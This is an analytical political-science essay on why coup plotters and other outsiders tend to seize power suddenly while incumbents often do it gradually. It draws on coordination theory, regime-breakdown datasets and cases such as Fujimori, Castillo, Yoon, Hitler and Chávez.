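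This gives officers a reason to act suddenly at particular moments. A strong general who expects to be dismissed next week should move this week. A weak general gains nothing by rushing, but waiting is also dangerous because the ruler may act in the meantime. Rulers don't dismiss every rival they notice. Baturo and Olar find that dismissals weaken other members of the elite but increase conflict within the regime, which lowers the ruler's chances of survival. A popular general may therefore keep the job for years, and has no need to hurry until dismissal looks likely.

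### The opening may close

Outsiders may also have to act while they are unusually strong. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) gives the best-known version of this idea, in a model with a poor majority and a rich elite. In a democracy the poor set the taxes, and the rich can respond with a coup. The coup succeeds if enough of the rich join, but it destroys a fraction of everyone's income in that period. During a recession there is less income to destroy, so the rich lose less by staging a coup.

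Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a coup destroys a fifth of the elite's income and that escaping future taxes is worth 15 to them. In a normal year they earn 100, so a coup would cost them 20, which is more than they would gain. In a recession they earn 60, so a coup would cost them 12 and leave them better off by 3.

The poor would like to prevent the coup by promising lower taxes. But when the economy recovers, the threat of a coup goes away, and the poor no longer have a reason to keep their promise. The rich can foresee this, so they take power instead of accepting the offer. In their later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson apply the same reasoning to revolutions. Citizens who can threaten the elite only for a short time have reason to distrust any concession that leaves the elite in charge.

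The argument helps explain why outsiders can't easily gain power gradually. A government that makes concessions to them out of fear can withdraw those concessions once the fear passes. By contrast, a friendly judge appointed by a president stays on the bench even if the president's popularity falls. An outsider who wants a gain to last has to take control of the institutions that could reverse it.

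Acemoglu and Robinson's model explains the speed of coups less well. A recession may last a year or two, which is long enough to prepare a coup slowly. They point to coups during economic trouble in Brazil in 1964, Chile in 1973 and Argentina in 1976, but these cases are evidence of when the plotters chose to act, not of how long they had been preparing. The model also treats the rich as a single player with no difficulty acting together, whereas a colonel's main difficulty is winning over other colonels.

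### Everyone has to commit at once

The political scientist Naunihal Singh focuses on that difficulty in *Seizing Power*, which draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh treats coups as coordination games, whereas earlier writers tended to treat them either as battles, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election among the powerful, which the more popular side wins. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that each person in a coordination game has an incentive to do what the others are doing, so each person's choice depends on what they expect the others to do.

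An officer who hears on the radio that the army has deposed the president may like the president. But the worst outcomes are to end up on the losing side or to send soldiers into a pointless fight with their own comrades. The safe choice is therefore to do what the other commanders seem to be doing, whether that is obeying the president or joining the plotters. Once officers believe their colleagues are backing one side, they have reason to back it too, even if most of them privately prefer the other. This is why a minority can win. On AXRP, Davidson gave the example of a plotter with a tenth of the army who succeeds because the rest don't know how many of their colleagues would resist.

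The plotters' main task is therefore to make success look certain. Australian Outlook reports that Singh calls this "making a fact", which means persuading senior officers that most of the army has already joined. It helps to seize the radio station and broadcast that the matter is settled, without spending too long on why the plotters are right. Davidson describes another example from the book, in which the plotters gather the top commanders, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

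This pressure requires speed more directly than the other three do. An officer who declares for the coup on Monday, when everyone else will decide on Friday, spends four days as a lone mutineer. Few people will volunteer for that, so open support can't build one battalion at a time. Doubt also tends to help the government, because officers who are unsure what is happening can keep following their existing orders. Once the conspiracy is public, the conspirators have perhaps a few hours to convince people.

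Singh's main evidence comes from Ghana, where the book closely examines seven coup attempts between 1967 and 1981. Most of the officers Singh interviewed, on both sides, said their political views had little to do with whom they supported. They looked for the likely winner and tried not to waste their soldiers' lives.

The attempt of 17 April 1967 shows how far a few people can get this way. Lieutenant Sam Arthur and a small part of the army's reconnaissance unit moved against the National Liberation Council, the military government that had overthrown Kwame Nkrumah the year before. They announced that they had taken power, but about four hours later, according to the newspaper Dawn, the Council announced that it had arrested them. Arthur, who said he had wanted to be the first lieutenant in history to lead a coup, was later executed by firing squad, as was another lieutenant.

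Singh argues that the attempt nearly succeeded because it created a "fog of coup" that made senior officers reluctant to resist. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that it collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters, which suggests that loyalty mattered more than the message. Both could be true. Arthur's announcement seems to have made officers hesitate for a few hours, but he didn't have enough support to use that time.

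Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, raises wider doubts about the theory, noting that seven of the book's eight case studies come from Ghana and that beliefs and civilians mattered more elsewhere. In the July 1944 plot, German officers would not turn against Hitler once they knew he was alive, whatever the conspirators told them about the army's support. In Japan in February 1936, some generals were inclined to back a revolt by junior officers until the emperor ordered the army to put it down. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took over a television station, but Erdoğan spoke to the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

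These cases count against Singh's claim that officers' ideology hardly matters, and they show that a quick start and a captured broadcaster are not enough for a coup to succeed. They are weaker evidence against the claim about speed, because none was a coup that succeeded slowly. All three failed within days, after people had stopped expecting them to succeed.

### Private attempts

Companies and mercenaries are in a worse position than colonels because they have no place in the chain of command and often no soldiers. Sudduth notes that civilians often start coup attempts but need at least tacit support from the military or another security force to succeed. A private actor can seek that support from its own government or a foreign one.

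United Fruit, an American banana company, was the largest landowner in Guatemala. After a land reform in 1952, President Jacobo Árbenz's government expropriated much of the company's uncultivated land and offered compensation based on the low value United Fruit had declared for tax. The company had money and well-connected lobbyists in Washington, but it had no army and no lawful way to replace a president.

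The CIA armed and trained a few hundred exiles under Carlos Castillo Armas, supplied aircraft, and ran a radio station that exaggerated the rebels' strength. Castillo Armas crossed the border on 18 June 1954, and Árbenz resigned nine days later. The invaders were weak, but many Guatemalan officers were unwilling to fight them because they feared the United States would intervene if the rebels lost. This is close to Singh's account, with a foreign power creating the expectation of victory.

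Exposure did little to stop the plot against Árbenz. His government had published evidence of it in January, five months before the invasion, but the organisers were abroad and under American protection, so Guatemala could not arrest them. This limits the argument about secrecy, which assumes that a government can reach the plotters it discovers. The timing fits the idea of a closing window somewhat better. Acemoglu and Robinson list Guatemala in 1954 among the cases in which the prospect of radical reform may have made a coup more likely while the reform was under way. Historians still disagree about how much United Fruit itself mattered, because Washington also saw Árbenz as an opening for communism.

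The plotters who targeted Equatorial Guinea in 2004 had no such protector. Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer, planned to overthrow President Teodoro Obiang and install Severo Moto, an opposition leader living in exile in Spain. Mann had private investors, about seventy men with an old Boeing 727, and an advance party of about fifteen in the capital, Malabo. The group still needed weapons and tried to buy them from Zimbabwe's state arms manufacturer, so the plan depended on the help, or at least the indifference, of another African government.

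It got neither. On 7 March 2004 the Zimbabwean authorities arrested Mann and the men from the plane at Harare airport, and Equatorial Guinea arrested the advance party. South African intelligence had learned of the plan beforehand, and the British government later admitted that it had received a report in January. At the invented rate used above, the probability that eighty-five people would keep a secret for one month is 0.43. The odds were probably a little better than that because many of the hired men said they had expected to guard mines in Congo, and so had less to give away. But the plot also had investors, suppliers and go-betweens, any of whom could talk.

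Yevgeny Prigozhin came much closer to having an army. His mercenary company, Wagner, had thousands of experienced fighters and heavy weapons, but it depended on the Russian state for money and equipment. Vladimir Putin later said that the state had paid about 86 billion roubles for Wagner's wages and bonuses in one year. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence. A week before the deadline, Wagner seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow.

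The threat of losing his command and the approaching deadline help explain why Prigozhin moved when he did. He may not have been trying to take over the government, since he said he wanted to remove the military leadership and did not call for Putin's removal. Either way, he needed regular commanders to join him, or at least to stop obeying the ministry. Few units resisted much as the column advanced, but no senior commander publicly changed sides. Within a day, Lukashenko brokered a deal and Prigozhin turned the column around about 200 kilometres from Moscow.

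## Does the historical record support the argument?

Árbenz's enemies, Mann and Prigozhin all tried to win within days, but examples of hasty outsiders are easy to find if you look for them. A fair test needs a list of every attempt to take power, fast or slow, failed or successful. Political scientists have built several lists that come close. These lists show fairly clearly that incumbents and outsiders take power under different conditions, but they contain much less evidence about speed, which is what the argument is about.

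### Two ways for a democracy to end

Ko Maeda's *Two Modes of Democratic Breakdown* (2010) separates democracies that fall to an outside force, such as the army, from those whose own elected leaders end them. Maeda treats the two as competing risks, a method also common in medical statistics. Each democracy faces both risks at once, and once one kind of breakdown happens, the other no longer can, just as a patient who dies in a car crash can no longer die of heart disease. The method allows each kind of breakdown to have its own causes.

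In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) uses the same distinction to sort 195 breakdowns from two databases, Polity and Freedom House. A third database, the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, has its own classification.

| Database | Starts in | Coup | Civil war or invasion | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | early 1800s | 44% | 8% | 49% |
| Lexical Index | early 1800s | 51% | 10% | 39% |
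| Freedom House | 1972 | 23% | 1% | 76% |

So incumbents were responsible for between two-fifths and three-quarters of breakdowns. The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Freedom House's data miss the middle of the twentieth century, when coups were common. The threshold probably matters too, because a drop from "free" to "partly free" counts as a breakdown in the Freedom House data, and a government can cause that drop without becoming a dictatorship.

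The coding rules come from Svolik. In a coup, armed or security forces help to remove an elected government by using or threatening violence. In an incumbent takeover, an elected leader undermines key parts of democracy, most often by abolishing or manipulating elections. If a year has more than one such change, Treisman counts only the first. In Panama in 1951, the president dissolved parliament and set aside the constitution, which provoked the army to remove him. Treisman classes this as an incumbent takeover. Neither definition includes speed, so these figures show who ended each democracy but not how quickly.

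*Which Democracies Will Last?* (Svolik 2014) tests whether democracies become safer as they age. Nobody can directly observe whether a democracy is secure, so Svolik uses a statistical model to look for a point when the risk of breakdown drops sharply and stays low. Svolik finds that new democracies reach such a point for coups but not for incumbent takeovers.

This is roughly what we would expect from the argument. A coup depends on officers believing that other officers will join, and decades of obedience probably make that harder to believe. But a president has much the same powers of appointment and decree whether the democracy is five or fifty years old.

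Other studies make a democracy's age look more protective. Treisman finds that countries with a long history of democracy are more likely to remain democratic, and Djuve finds that incumbent takeovers are very rare in established democracies. None of the takeovers in Djuve's data happened in a country that scored above 0.75 on the electoral democracy index, a 0-to-1 scale from the research project V-Dem. The findings may be compatible, because a country can hold elections for thirty years and still score below 0.75. A fall in the risk of a rare event is also hard to detect, so the lack of a clear drop for takeovers doesn't prove that the risk stays level.

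### What courts and legislatures predict

If incumbents mostly work through the law and outsiders mostly break it, strong courts should hold back incumbents more than outsiders. Djuve tests this with V-Dem's ratings of how far courts and legislatures constrain the executive in practice, and with data on regimes going back to 1789.

Incumbent takeovers are most likely where constraints on the ruler are moderate. Djuve explains this by incentive and opportunity. An unconstrained ruler can already do almost anything and has little reason to change the rules. Strong courts give a ruler a reason to change them but no opportunity. Under moderate constraints, judges and legislators are strong enough to get in the ruler's way but too weak to prevent their own removal. The pattern holds when Djuve controls for a country's overall level of democracy.

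*How democracies prevail* (2021), which also uses V-Dem's ratings, finds that the stronger a democracy's judicial constraints are, the more resilient it tends to be. This can fit with Djuve's finding because the sample contains only democracies, most of which probably lie past the peak of Djuve's hump-shaped curve, where risk falls as constraints increase.

Djuve then runs the same kind of model for coups and finds no significant effect of either courts or legislatures. This is the best statistical evidence that incumbents and outsiders respond to different obstacles, but it is weaker than it looks because the estimates for coups have the same hump shape as those for takeovers and are just too imprecise to rule out zero effect. To show that courts matter more for takeovers than for coups, Djuve would have to test the difference between the two effects. One estimate can be significant and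 the other not, even when the difference between them isn't significant.

The coup model also includes the level of democracy, *d*, and its square. Using the coefficients from the version with judicial constraints, the part of the predicted log-odds of a coup that depends on democracy is

12.787*d* − 15.744*d*²

which is highest at *d* = 12.787 / (2 × 15.744), or about 0.41. So coups, like takeovers, are most likely in half-built democracies. Those countries also tend to have half-built courts, and the model may be crediting to democracy in general some of what courts do in particular.

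Economic crises don't separate officeholders from outsiders either. Researchers had already linked crises to coups, and Djuve and Carl Henrik Knutsen find that crises also make incumbents more likely to change the rules in their own favor. They find no such link between crises and democratization by incumbents. Crises therefore seem to give presidents an opening much as they do colonels, so the idea of a closing window is less useful for explaining why outsiders in particular would have to hurry.

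### Fewer coups

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) finds that coups and changes guided by the incumbent are the two most common ways regimes end. Its data show cycles rather than a steady trend. In the article introducing their dataset, Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010. About half succeeded, but coups became much rarer towards the end of that period.

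Incumbents now cause most democratic breakdowns. Treisman attributes this almost entirely to the fall in coups and argues that incumbents are not ending democracies at a historically unusual rate. Suppose coups end 2 percent of democracies a year and incumbents end 1 percent, a third of all breakdowns. If the coup rate falls to 0.25 percent, the incumbents' share rises to four-fifths, even though they still end 1 percent of democracies a year.

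V-Dem's data suggest that democracies have also become more likely to start declining. *How democracies prevail* identifies periods of sustained decline, which begin when a democracy's score drops by at least 0.01 in a year and count only if the total drop reaches 0.10. There were 96 between 1900 and 2019, and 59 of them began after 1992. The total number of years in which democracies were at risk was about the same before and after that date, so the yearly chance that a democracy would start to decline rose from roughly 2 percent to 3. Of the 84 declines that had ended by 2019, all but 19 led to the breakdown of democracy.

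Treisman acknowledges that failures have risen on V-Dem's measure, while on most other measures they look flat or even falling. The trend therefore depends a good deal on the choice of database. The V-Dem episodes also include declines that ended in coups, such as Mali's in 2012, so incumbents weren't responsible for all of them.

Coups have also become more common again since 2020. Soldiers took power in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2020 and 2023, and in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger's capital fought for several hours against forces loyal to the country's military ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani. The fighting was an apparent attempt to seize power, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase*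 (2026) reports that state media blamed hundreds of disaffected soldiers, and that loyal troops lost an airbase but retook it within hours.

The attempt in Niger was as quick as the argument would predict, but Treisman's and Svolik's figures would not include it, because Tchiani had come to power in a coup and Niger was no longer a democracy. Studies of democratic breakdown leave out coups against dictators and juntas, so they understate how active outsiders still are.

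Small differences between coup counts shouldn't carry much weight, because the lists keep changing. Powell and Thyne added the Niger attempt to their data within the day and said that substantial revisions would follow. In February 2026 the Cline Center added 67 events to its list, 47 of which it found by checking another dataset. A week later it issued a correction because it had labelled the Guinea-Bissau coup as only a conspiracy.

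### Incumbents succeed more often, but not because they go slowly

Zhu compiled a dataset of "autocoups", defined as an incumbent's extension of time in office beyond the original limit by extra-constitutional means. It contains 83 attempts in 63 countries between 1945 and 2023, of which 64, or 77 percent, succeeded. Zhu contrasts this with the 50 percent success rate of ordinary coups and offers several reasons for the gap. Incumbents control state resources and already have influence over courts and security forces. They can also present their actions as legal, and they have time to win over elites because autocoups tend to unfold gradually.

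The last of these reasons would support the argument, but another dataset makes it doubtful. John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times in December 2024, count 46 attempted self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, more than four in five of which succeeded. They include only attempts that involved an illegal act and leave out term extensions that a legislature and the courts approve. These openly illegal attempts did not fail more often than the mostly legalistic ones on Zhu's list, as they should have if patience and legal cover made incumbents successful.

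Zhu's breakdown by method points the same way.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing re-election where the rules barred it | 37 | 26 |
| Removing term limits | 10 | 10 |
| Declaring the leader president for life | 7 | 7 |
| Delaying or cancelling elections | 8 | 8 |
| Refusing to accept an election result | 3 | 0 |

Asking for one more term, about the mildest method on the list, failed in 11 of 37 cases, while cancelling the election never failed. Declaring oneself president for life supposedly never failed either, although Zhu's text describes Sukarno's attempt in Indonesia as a failure. Zhu concludes that success depends on how much control a leader already has and much less on how flagrant the violation is. A president who can cancel an election without trouble has usually brought the courts and the army under control beforehand.

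Small steps may therefore matter more as preparation for a big one than as a disguise. If so, many of the sudden self-coups on Chin and Wright's list could be the last stage of a gradual takeover.

Incumbents may also go slowly because a failed self-coup usually drives them from office, which could deter them even when the chance of success is four in five. Chin and Wright found only one leader who stayed in office for more than a year after a failed self-coup and finished the term, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, and even he had to accept early elections in which he would not stand. The rest lost office sooner, through a coup, impeachment or some other route. By contrast, a president who loses a vote on a constitutional amendment may well finish the term, and Zhu's data have a separate category for that outcome.

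These success rates don't measure the odds that a typical president or colonel would face. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out that coups are rare yet often succeed, which implies that plotters act only when their chances look good. For example, a hundred colonels might want to seize power, ten with a 50 percent chance of success and ninety with a 5 percent chance. If only the ten try, half of recorded coups succeed, even though the average chance across all hundred colonels is below 10 percent.

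Presidents also choose when to try, and the attempts they abandon are harder to see. A president who suggests a third term, reads the polls and drops the idea will probably never enter a dataset. Zhu's 77 percent is therefore probably too high.

Success is also defined differently for the two groups. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, whereas Zhu counts an autocoup as successful only if the incumbent extends their time in office. Zhu finds that leaders who came in through a coup do not fall significantly sooner than those who carried out an autocoup. But this comparison excludes leaders who lasted less than 180 days, including plotters who took power and lost it a month later.

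### What the definitions settle in advance

A list of coups would not include a president who took power gradually. The Center for Systemic Peace's codebook even lists "auto-coups" among the events it does not consider coups.

The lists of incumbents have the opposite problem, because they mix slow takeovers with fast ones, as Djuve's broad self-coup category does. Zhu assigns one date to each attempt, and where a leader extended a term in stages, picks a pivotal event such as a referendum. Zhu's definition depends on time in office, so Fujimori's sudden takeover in Peru enters the data as a constitutional amendment, dated not to his closure of congress in April 1992 but to the new constitution of 1993, which allowed him to run again.

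Even "self-coup", as Chin and Wright use the term, refers more to illegal, observable acts than to fast ones. Over half of their cases involved attacks on the courts or the legislature, and around 40 percent were attempts to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office, which can go on for weeks. Only a quarter involved a declaration of emergency. They find that self-coups have been the leading cause of democratic breakdown since the early 1990s, and that a third of all attempts by elected leaders came in the past decade. These findings count against the view that incumbents have given up on openly illegal methods, but they don't establish how quickly those leaders moved.

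Testing the argument properly requires data that record how fast each attempt to take power was separately from who made it. No such dataset seems to exist, but three come close in different ways.

In *Incumbent takeovers*, Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) combine eleven existing datasets with their own research to list 495 takeover events by 279 leaders between 1918 and 2019. They estimate when each takeover began, how long the leader took to reach that point and how long the takeover lasted. The average is nearly two events per leader, which is at least compatible with a strategy of repeated steps. The dataset covers both democracies and autocracies, partly because a protracted takeover often turns a democracy into an autocracy, as Hugo Chávez's did in Venezuela. But it includes only incumbents, so it can't be used on its own to compare them with outsiders.

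The Cline Center records the type of actor behind each event in its coup dataset. The 1,161 events include coups by soldiers, rebels and dissidents as well as auto-coups, and an event can have more than one label. For example, the Center classes the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both a dissident coup and an auto-coup. But every event is some kind of coup or coup plot, so the dataset would not include a president who captured the courts over eight years without a decisive illegal act.

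Each V-Dem episode has a start and an end regardless of who was responsible, and the definition of an episode does not favor fast or slow declines. The 96 episodes cover 516 years of democratic government, an average of a little over five years each. The data do not identify who caused each decline.

A researcher could combine the last two by marking which V-Dem episodes included a coup and comparing how long each group lasted. That would be fairer than any comparison of a coup list with a takeover list, because neither group would be slow or fast by definition. But V-Dem's scores are yearly, so a coup that took an afternoon would look the same as a purge that took ten months. Some coups also end a decline that an incumbent began, as in Panama in 1951. The most serious problem is that an outsider who gained power slowly would not be on a coup list, and so would be counted as an incumbent.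 Someone would have to read the history of each episode and decide who drove it, which is feasible with fewer than a hundred cases.

Baturo and Tolstrup's data would also allow a narrower test among incumbents alone. If legal levers make gradual takeovers possible, leaders with many levers should behave differently from leaders with few, though it isn't obvious how. Orbán had more levers than most and used them quickly, so having many may shorten a takeover rather than prolong it.

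### Patient outsiders can become incumbents

Some of the difference in speed could come from the kind of person who ends up in each position, rather than from the position itself. A politician who can win a national vote has a party, a following and usually some skill at bargaining. A colonel who plots a coup may have none of these, and might not move gradually even with a president's powers.

The clearest test is a person who tried to take power both from outside office and while holding it, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela. As a lieutenant colonel in February 1992, he led a coup that collapsed within a day. He was imprisoned until 1994 and won the presidential election of December 1998. He then called an assembly to write a new constitution, and he and his successor dismantled the checks on the presidency over many years. Chávez thus moved suddenly before he held office and gradually afterward,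 as we would expect if the argument is right.

But between 1992 and 1998 Chávez also gained millions of voters, whose support gave him both the presidency and the referendum victories that let him proceed by legal steps. Sadat had little following of his own when he inherited Egypt's presidency on Gamal Abdel Nasser's death, yet he also moved step by step. This suggests that holding office partly explains the gradual approach, even without a large following. Vice-presidents and deputies who succeed a dead leader would be a good sample for testing this, since they do not have to win a national election or stage a coup to get the job.

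Chávez's career also shows a problem with dividing people into officeholders and outsiders. Outsiders in a democracy can seek executive power slowly and lawfully by running for office. If they win, they become incumbents, and any later takeover counts as an incumbent's even if they planned it years earlier. The outsiders who remain in the data are disproportionately those who could not win an election, did not want to wait for one or lived in a country that did not hold them. Outsiders appear hasty partly because of this sorting, and a better dataset of coups would not correct for it.

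## When do incumbents act suddenly and outsiders gradually?

### The same person, in and out of office

More than sixty years before Chávez, Adolf Hitler also led a failed coup, later gained office, and used it to dismantle the constitution. His career is a second test of whether holding office changes a person's method of taking power.

On 8 November 1923 Hitler and armed followers burst into a Munich beer hall where Bavaria's leaders were meeting. The men who controlled the state government, the local army and the police agreed at gunpoint to support a march on Berlin, but withdrew their support as soon as they got away. The next day the police fired on the marchers and ended the putsch.

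Hitler entered government lawfully in January 1933, when President Paul von Hindenburg made him chancellor. Only two other Nazis sat in the cabinet, but one of them, Hermann Göring, also took charge of the police in Prussia, where most Germans lived. After a fire in the parliament building, Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended civil liberties. On 23 March parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws on its own. The act needed a two-thirds majority, and Hitler got one by locking up Communist deputies and winning over the Catholic Centre Party. By mid-July the Nazis were the only legal party.

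Holding office changed Hitler's method, but he still acted quickly. The Enabling Act passed 52 days after he was appointed chancellor. He probably hurried partly because the president could dismiss a chancellor at any time, and three chancellors had lost the job in the eight months before his appointment.

Chávez took much longer. When he became president in February 1999, his allies held about a third of the seats in Congress, and the constitution had no procedure for calling an assembly to replace it. But the Supreme Court had just ruled that the government could ask voters whether they wanted one. Voters approved one, and his supporters won over 90 percent of its seats. The new constitution lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and allowed immediate re-election. In 2004 Chávez's allies in the legislature enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32. He lost a referendum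 on abolishing term limits in 2007 and won another in 2009, ten years after taking office. Weyland (2013) calls this way of governing "discriminatory legalism", meaning the government used the law at its own discretion to weaken and intimidate the opposition.

Like Chávez, Hitler broke the law openly when he had no legal power and relied far more on law once he had it. But much besides office had changed for both men. In 1923 Hitler led a regional movement. By 1933 he had the largest party in parliament and several hundred thousand brownshirts, six million Germans were unemployed, and conservative politicians had invited him into government. Chávez's failed coup had made him famous, and by 1998 voters had given up on the two parties that used to share power in Venezuela. Both men had also learned from failure. After prison Hitler told his followers that they would have to outvote their opponents,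 a view he had reached eight years before he held any office.

The contrast between Hitler and Chávez in office is harder to explain by position, since both headed the government. Hitler needed weeks to escape parliament's control, while Chávez needed years to escape term limits. Chávez had a fixed term and could expect to still be in office the next year, whereas President Hindenburg could dismiss Hitler at any time.

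### Three presidents who acted within hours

Some incumbents take power suddenly. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) counts 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, which he distinguishes from incremental takeovers by their suddenness and illegality. Baturo and Tolstrup count 495 takeovers of all speeds, but over a longer period, so the two figures don't give an exact share. Still, sudden takeovers look like a sizeable minority.

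Incumbents who tried to seize power suddenly include Alberto Fujimori in Peru in 1992, Pedro Castillo in Peru in 2022, and Yoon Suk Yeol in South Korea in 2024. Fujimori succeeded, while Castillo and Yoon failed within hours. Four circumstances might explain why they hurried.

| | Fujimori, April 1992 | Castillo, December 2022 | Yoon, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legislature** | Opposition majority, at first cooperative | Opposition majority | Opposition majority, rejecting bills and cutting the budget |
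| **Threat of removal** | No vote pending | Vote due that afternoon | No vote pending |
| **Time left in term** | 3 years 3 months | 3 years 7 months | 2 years 5 months |
| **Army** | High command on his side | Refused to follow him | Sent troops, who used limited force |

Fujimori's party held fewer than a fifth of the seats in Peru's lower house, but Mauceri (1997), in *Return of the caudillo*, notes that Congress had passed almost all of his legislative agenda and had temporarily given him special powers to legislate. Opposition grew in late 1991. The special powers expired that November, and in February 1992 Congress passed a law restricting presidential decrees. So Fujimori could still govern through legal means, but those means were weakening.

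Fujimori also had no practical legal way to get rid of Congress. The constitution let a president dissolve the lower house only after it had brought down three cabinets, which a careful opposition could avoid doing. Kenney (2024), in *Why the Self-Coup?*, concludes that this mechanism was useless to Fujimori, and that a rational president in his position could have foreseen in 1990 that he would want to dissolve the house before 1995. Kenney can't establish whether Fujimori planned the self-coup from the start. Mauceri also considers Fujimori's precise reasons unclear, and notes that many of Fujimori's allies thought free-market reforms would go better under authoritarian rule.

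Fujimori did have the army's support. The self-coup took one evening, but he had spent two years building support among the high command, business and foreign lenders, according to Mauceri. Pajuelo, in *5 de abril tres décadas después*, describes the president, his adviser Vladimiro Montesinos and General Nicolás Hermoza as the visible face of the regime.

Castillo had almost none of this. By the time he took office in 2021, presidents and legislators in Peru were routinely using removal votes and threats of dissolution against each other, as Review of Democracy's *Autocratization without Spectacle* (2026) recounts. On 7 December 2022, a few hours before Congress was due to hold its third debate on removing him, he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and would rule by decree. The armed forces and police refused to go along, his ministers resigned, and Congress removed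 him with 101 of its 130 votes. He might have survived the vote without the announcement, because removal needed 87 votes and only 73 members had voted to open the debate.

Yoon's opponents controlled the National Assembly but were eight seats short of the 200 they needed to impeach him. At his trial he argued that their repeated impeachments of officials and their budget cuts made it impossible to govern, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. The court agreed with a small part of this, acknowledging that the constitution offers too few ways to break such a deadlock, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026). It still sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection, because he had used soldiers to stop the Assembly from working.

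Yoon's act was less sudden than it looked. An appeals court found on 4 December 2026 that he had approved drone flights into North Korea beforehand, hoping to provoke a reaction that would create the conditions for martial law, as The Korea Times reported in *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). An incumbent who plans to break the law openly has to keep the plan secret, as a plotter does. That may be why Yoon began without first securing the support of his own party's leaders, which Chin and Wright, in Asia Times, call very unusual. Eighteen of the party's 108 legislators joined the vote that ended martial law about two and a half hours after he declared it.

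Of the four circumstances, only a hostile legislature was present in all three cases, and it is too common to explain them, because many presidents govern for years without a majority and never call in the army. None of the three was close to the end of his term. Only Castillo faced an imminent vote on his removal. Support from the army ranged from firm to nonexistent, so it seems to explain who succeeds better than who acts suddenly. *Latin-American Autogolpes* (Cameron 1998) compares Fujimori with President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala, who tried to copy him in 1993. Similar events led up to both self-coups, but Fujimori won re-election and Serrano went into exile.

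### Blocked levers, or too little time?

Incumbents may act suddenly when someone has blocked them from using the powers of their office, or when they expect to lose those powers soon.

Presidents who expect the legislature to remove them may shut it down first, according to a theory by the political scientist Gretchen Helmke, reviewed in *Breakdown, Cooperation, or Backsliding?* (Doyle 2020). Helmke studied crises between branches of government in 18 Latin American countries from 1985 to 2008 and asked why the two sides don't bargain, since a crisis is risky for both. A president who knew exactly how much the legislature would tolerate could offer a deal just inside that limit. But presidents have to guess, and they often concede too little or too late, so the legislature removes them. The danger is greatest for presidents with strong formal powers and few supporters in the legislature,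 because they are tempted to push further than their support allows.

However, Cleary and Öztürk draw on Helmke's work in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?* to predict that incumbents will begin gradually. A president who may be in a weak position, and who doesn't know how united or angry the opposition will be, has good reason to take a small step and see what happens. So the same weakness and uncertainty could lead a president either to strike first or to act cautiously.

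Whether a president acts gradually or suddenly probably depends on whether there is time to see how others react. A small step is a useful test only if the president is still in office when the reaction comes and can adjust the next step. Castillo faced a removal vote within hours, which left him no time to learn from a small step.

Park Chung-hee of South Korea is a good test of the refinement because he used both the gradual and the sudden method in the same office. In 1969 the constitution limited him to two terms, and his party had the two-thirds majority needed to amend it. The party passed an amendment allowing a third term in a late-night session without the opposition, and voters approved it in a referendum. In the 1971 election the party fell to 55 percent of the seats, too few to pass another amendment allowing a fourth term. In October 1972 Park declared martial law, dissolved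 the legislature and had a new constitution drafted that let him stay in office indefinitely.

Fujimori moved in the opposite direction, from a sudden seizure of power to gradual steps. Foreign pressure after the self-coup forced him to hold elections for a new congress, which his supporters won. From then on he mostly used votes. Mauceri recounts that in 1996 Congress passed a measure reinterpreting the new constitution so that Fujimori could run again in 2000. When the Constitutional Tribunal objected the next year, Congress removed the judges responsible. The removal was unconstitutional, but it was one step in a series and no soldiers took part. Park and Fujimori each kept the same title throughout, but their legislatures' willingness to vote for what they wanted changed.

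Incumbents may also act suddenly when their powers are intact but they are running out of time to use them. In June 1975 an Indian court annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament because of malpractice in her campaign. Her party held about two-thirds of the lower house, so it could have kept passing almost any law she wanted. Thirteen days after the ruling, with an appeal still undecided, she had the president proclaim an emergency, and the police arrested opposition leaders overnight. The constitution gave her government this power, but she used it to make a sudden change. Donald Trump had lost an election and had two weeks left in office when his supporters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze 2022) classes this as an attempted self-coup by the president.

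These examples are all of leaders who did something drastic, so they make the refinement look better than it is. Many incumbents in the same position leave office, so it can at best predict how an incumbent will act if they act at all. Carlos Menem of Argentina argued that his first term shouldn't count towards the limit because it had begun under an older constitution. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in March 1999, and Menem left office that year. Colombia's Álvaro Uribe also gave up after a court blocked a third term. Zhu finds that Latin American presidents often succeed in getting one extra term and mostly accept defeat if they try for more.

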